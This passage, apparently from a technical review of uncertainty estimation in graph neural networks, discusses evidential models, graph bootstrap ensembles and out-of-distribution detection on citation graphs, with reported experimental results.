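For a paper whose true class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal parameters are (10, 2) with $\lambda = 0.1$ and (901, 101) with $\lambda = 0.001$. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.055 bits with the larger $\lambda$ and about 0.0007 bits with the smaller one, whether there are a hundred papers or a million. The choice of $\lambda$ also changes the prediction. The parameters (10, 2) give the first class a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.90, so part of the apparent ambiguity in the data comes from $\lambda$.

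GPN-LOP has the same problem, and any difference between the distributions it mixes also adds epistemic uncertainty that may remain as the graph grows. S-BGCN-K can do better because its target includes evidence from nearby labelled nodes, which accumulates as a dense graph grows. But the class probabilities implied by that evidence may converge to the wrong values, and dropout can still cause some variation between runs.

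The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. From 500 to 10,000 nodes, the epistemic uncertainty of GPN, GPN-LOP and CUQ-GNN stayed roughly constant, while S-BGCN-K's fell without becoming negligible. But some of these models were poorly trained, so their flat curves are weak evidence by themselves. On the first family of graphs, GPN classified only 56% of nodes correctly, and one variant of it 16%, barely better than guessing among seven classes. The version of CUQ-GNN with PageRank averaging is better evidence, because its uncertainty stayed flat while it classified 94% of the nodes correctly.

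### Graph bootstrap ensembles

An evidential model trains once on one graph, so it has no way to register how different its answer would have been on another graph from the same process. Bootstrapping imitates that other graph by resampling. Meneghini and colleagues resample only the links and keep the nodes, features and labels:

1. For each node $i$, find the 20 nodes most similar to it.
2. Estimate the probability of a link from $i$ to $j$ as the share of those 20 nodes that have a link to $j$.
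3. Average this with the estimate from $j$ to $i$. If 6 of the 20 nodes similar to $i$ link to $j$, and 2 of the 20 similar to $j$ link to $i$, the probability is 0.2.
4. Draw 25 new graphs with these probabilities and train four networks on each, with different random starts.

The disagreement among the 100 networks splits into two parts. Averaging the four networks on each graph and comparing the 25 averages gives the part due to the data. The disagreement within each group of four is the part due to random training.

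As the first family of graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, epistemic uncertainty fell by 94% with GCNs, 91% with APPNP and 61% with GATs. On the block graphs it fell by 94%, 92% and 34%, though not steadily with GATs. Ordinary ensembles of ten networks that differ only in their random initialization showed no consistent fall. Such ensembles disagree very little on real citation graphs (the epistemic collapse described earlier), but that does not mean their disagreement shrinks as information increases.

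Even the random-training part shrank in the bootstrap ensembles, though not in the ordinary ones. This may be partly because, on the synthetic graphs, the bootstrap finds similar nodes by their true hidden positions, which determine the links and shape the classes. Real graphs don't provide these positions, and the ordinary ensembles never receive them. On the first family, bootstrapping also raised the accuracy of the APPNP ensemble from 81% to 95%, so the networks seem to have learned from graphs that were cleaner as well as varied.

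The second condition for consistency remains open. Meneghini and colleagues compared the spread of the bootstrap predictions with the spread of predictions from graphs freshly drawn from the true process. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the largest possible distance, the gap on the first family stayed near 0.21 for GCNs and 0.29 for APPNP at every size, and grew from 0.45 to 0.62 for GATs. They describe the GCN and APPNP results as good agreement, but the gap should have fallen towards zero if both sets of predictions were settling on the same answer. The bootstrap predictions may be converging on an answer that is somewhat off.

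*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes this risk in general terms. Methods that measure epistemic uncertainty by the spread of predictions don't capture bias, an error that all the predictions share, so it shows up as aleatoric uncertainty instead. Resampling the links therefore cannot reveal a mistake that every resampled network makes.

Meneghini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that graph bootstraps are consistent, and that standard real graphs can't be used for this test because nobody knows the process that would generate more of them. Their synthetic graphs are also far denser than citation graphs. The average number of links per node grows from 62 to 1,245 in the first family, compared with 4.5 in PubMed. They suggest using real graphs that grow over time, but the topics in a citation graph also change as it grows, which would mix new information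 with distribution shift.

### A detector can be useful without being epistemic

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential models can still be useful despite the theorem if they are understood as energy-based OOD detectors, which can work well even though their scores don't measure what the model has yet to learn. The growth test doesn't contradict this. GPN fails the test, but its epistemic score was still its best one for detecting left-out classes on PubMed.

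The bootstrap ensembles show the converse. The next table compares them with ordinary ensembles on real citation graphs, using GCNs and the epistemic score. AUROC and accuracy on ID nodes are in percent, with the ordinary ensemble first.

| Graph | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0 → 68.3 | 54.0 → 98.3 | 81.6 → 68.7 |
| CiteSeer | 67.4 → 35.5 | 58.1 → 97.0 | 70.6 → 66.7 |
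| PubMed | 73.3 → 56.8 | 37.5 → 78.0 | 85.4 → 82.9 |

Bootstrapping made the ensembles much better at detecting noisy features but worse at detecting new classes and at classification. One likely reason is that many of the new links in the resampled graphs join nodes of different classes. The share of links within a class fell from 79% to 60% on CoraML and from 74% to 45% on CiteSeer. Without the nodes' hidden positions, the bootstrap measures similarity by shared neighbours, which are scarce in sparse graphs. The method is also slow, taking about 2.3 hours to create the 25 graphs for ogbn-arxiv before training any of the 100 networks.

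Li and colleagues give a deeper reason to expect a gap between the two goals. They argue that, with unlimited ID data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though OOD inputs still exist. They trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise three kinds of image and found that its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of an ordinary network. Meneghini and colleagues' conditions apply only to nodes from the process being learned, so a score can meet them whether or not it stays high for a paper from a new field.

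Evidential models vary in how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. On graphs, Yu and colleagues' probe with both penalties ranked first at detecting left-out classes. On ImageNet, *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, places evidential models among the worst at OOD detection. These include the Posterior Network, the image model on which GPN builds.

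Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods from that library on data that several people had labelled, which let them estimate the regret directly. Some methods ranked at the top by one criterion and at the bottom by another, and the rankings for OOD detection and for regret had little in common. They recommend stating which decision a score is meant to support. A library that wants to flag papers from new fields needs a test with left-out classes or later years. Paplhám and colleagues also show that neither the OOD score nor the regret is the ideal guide to which papers to label next. The best choice is the paper whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error.
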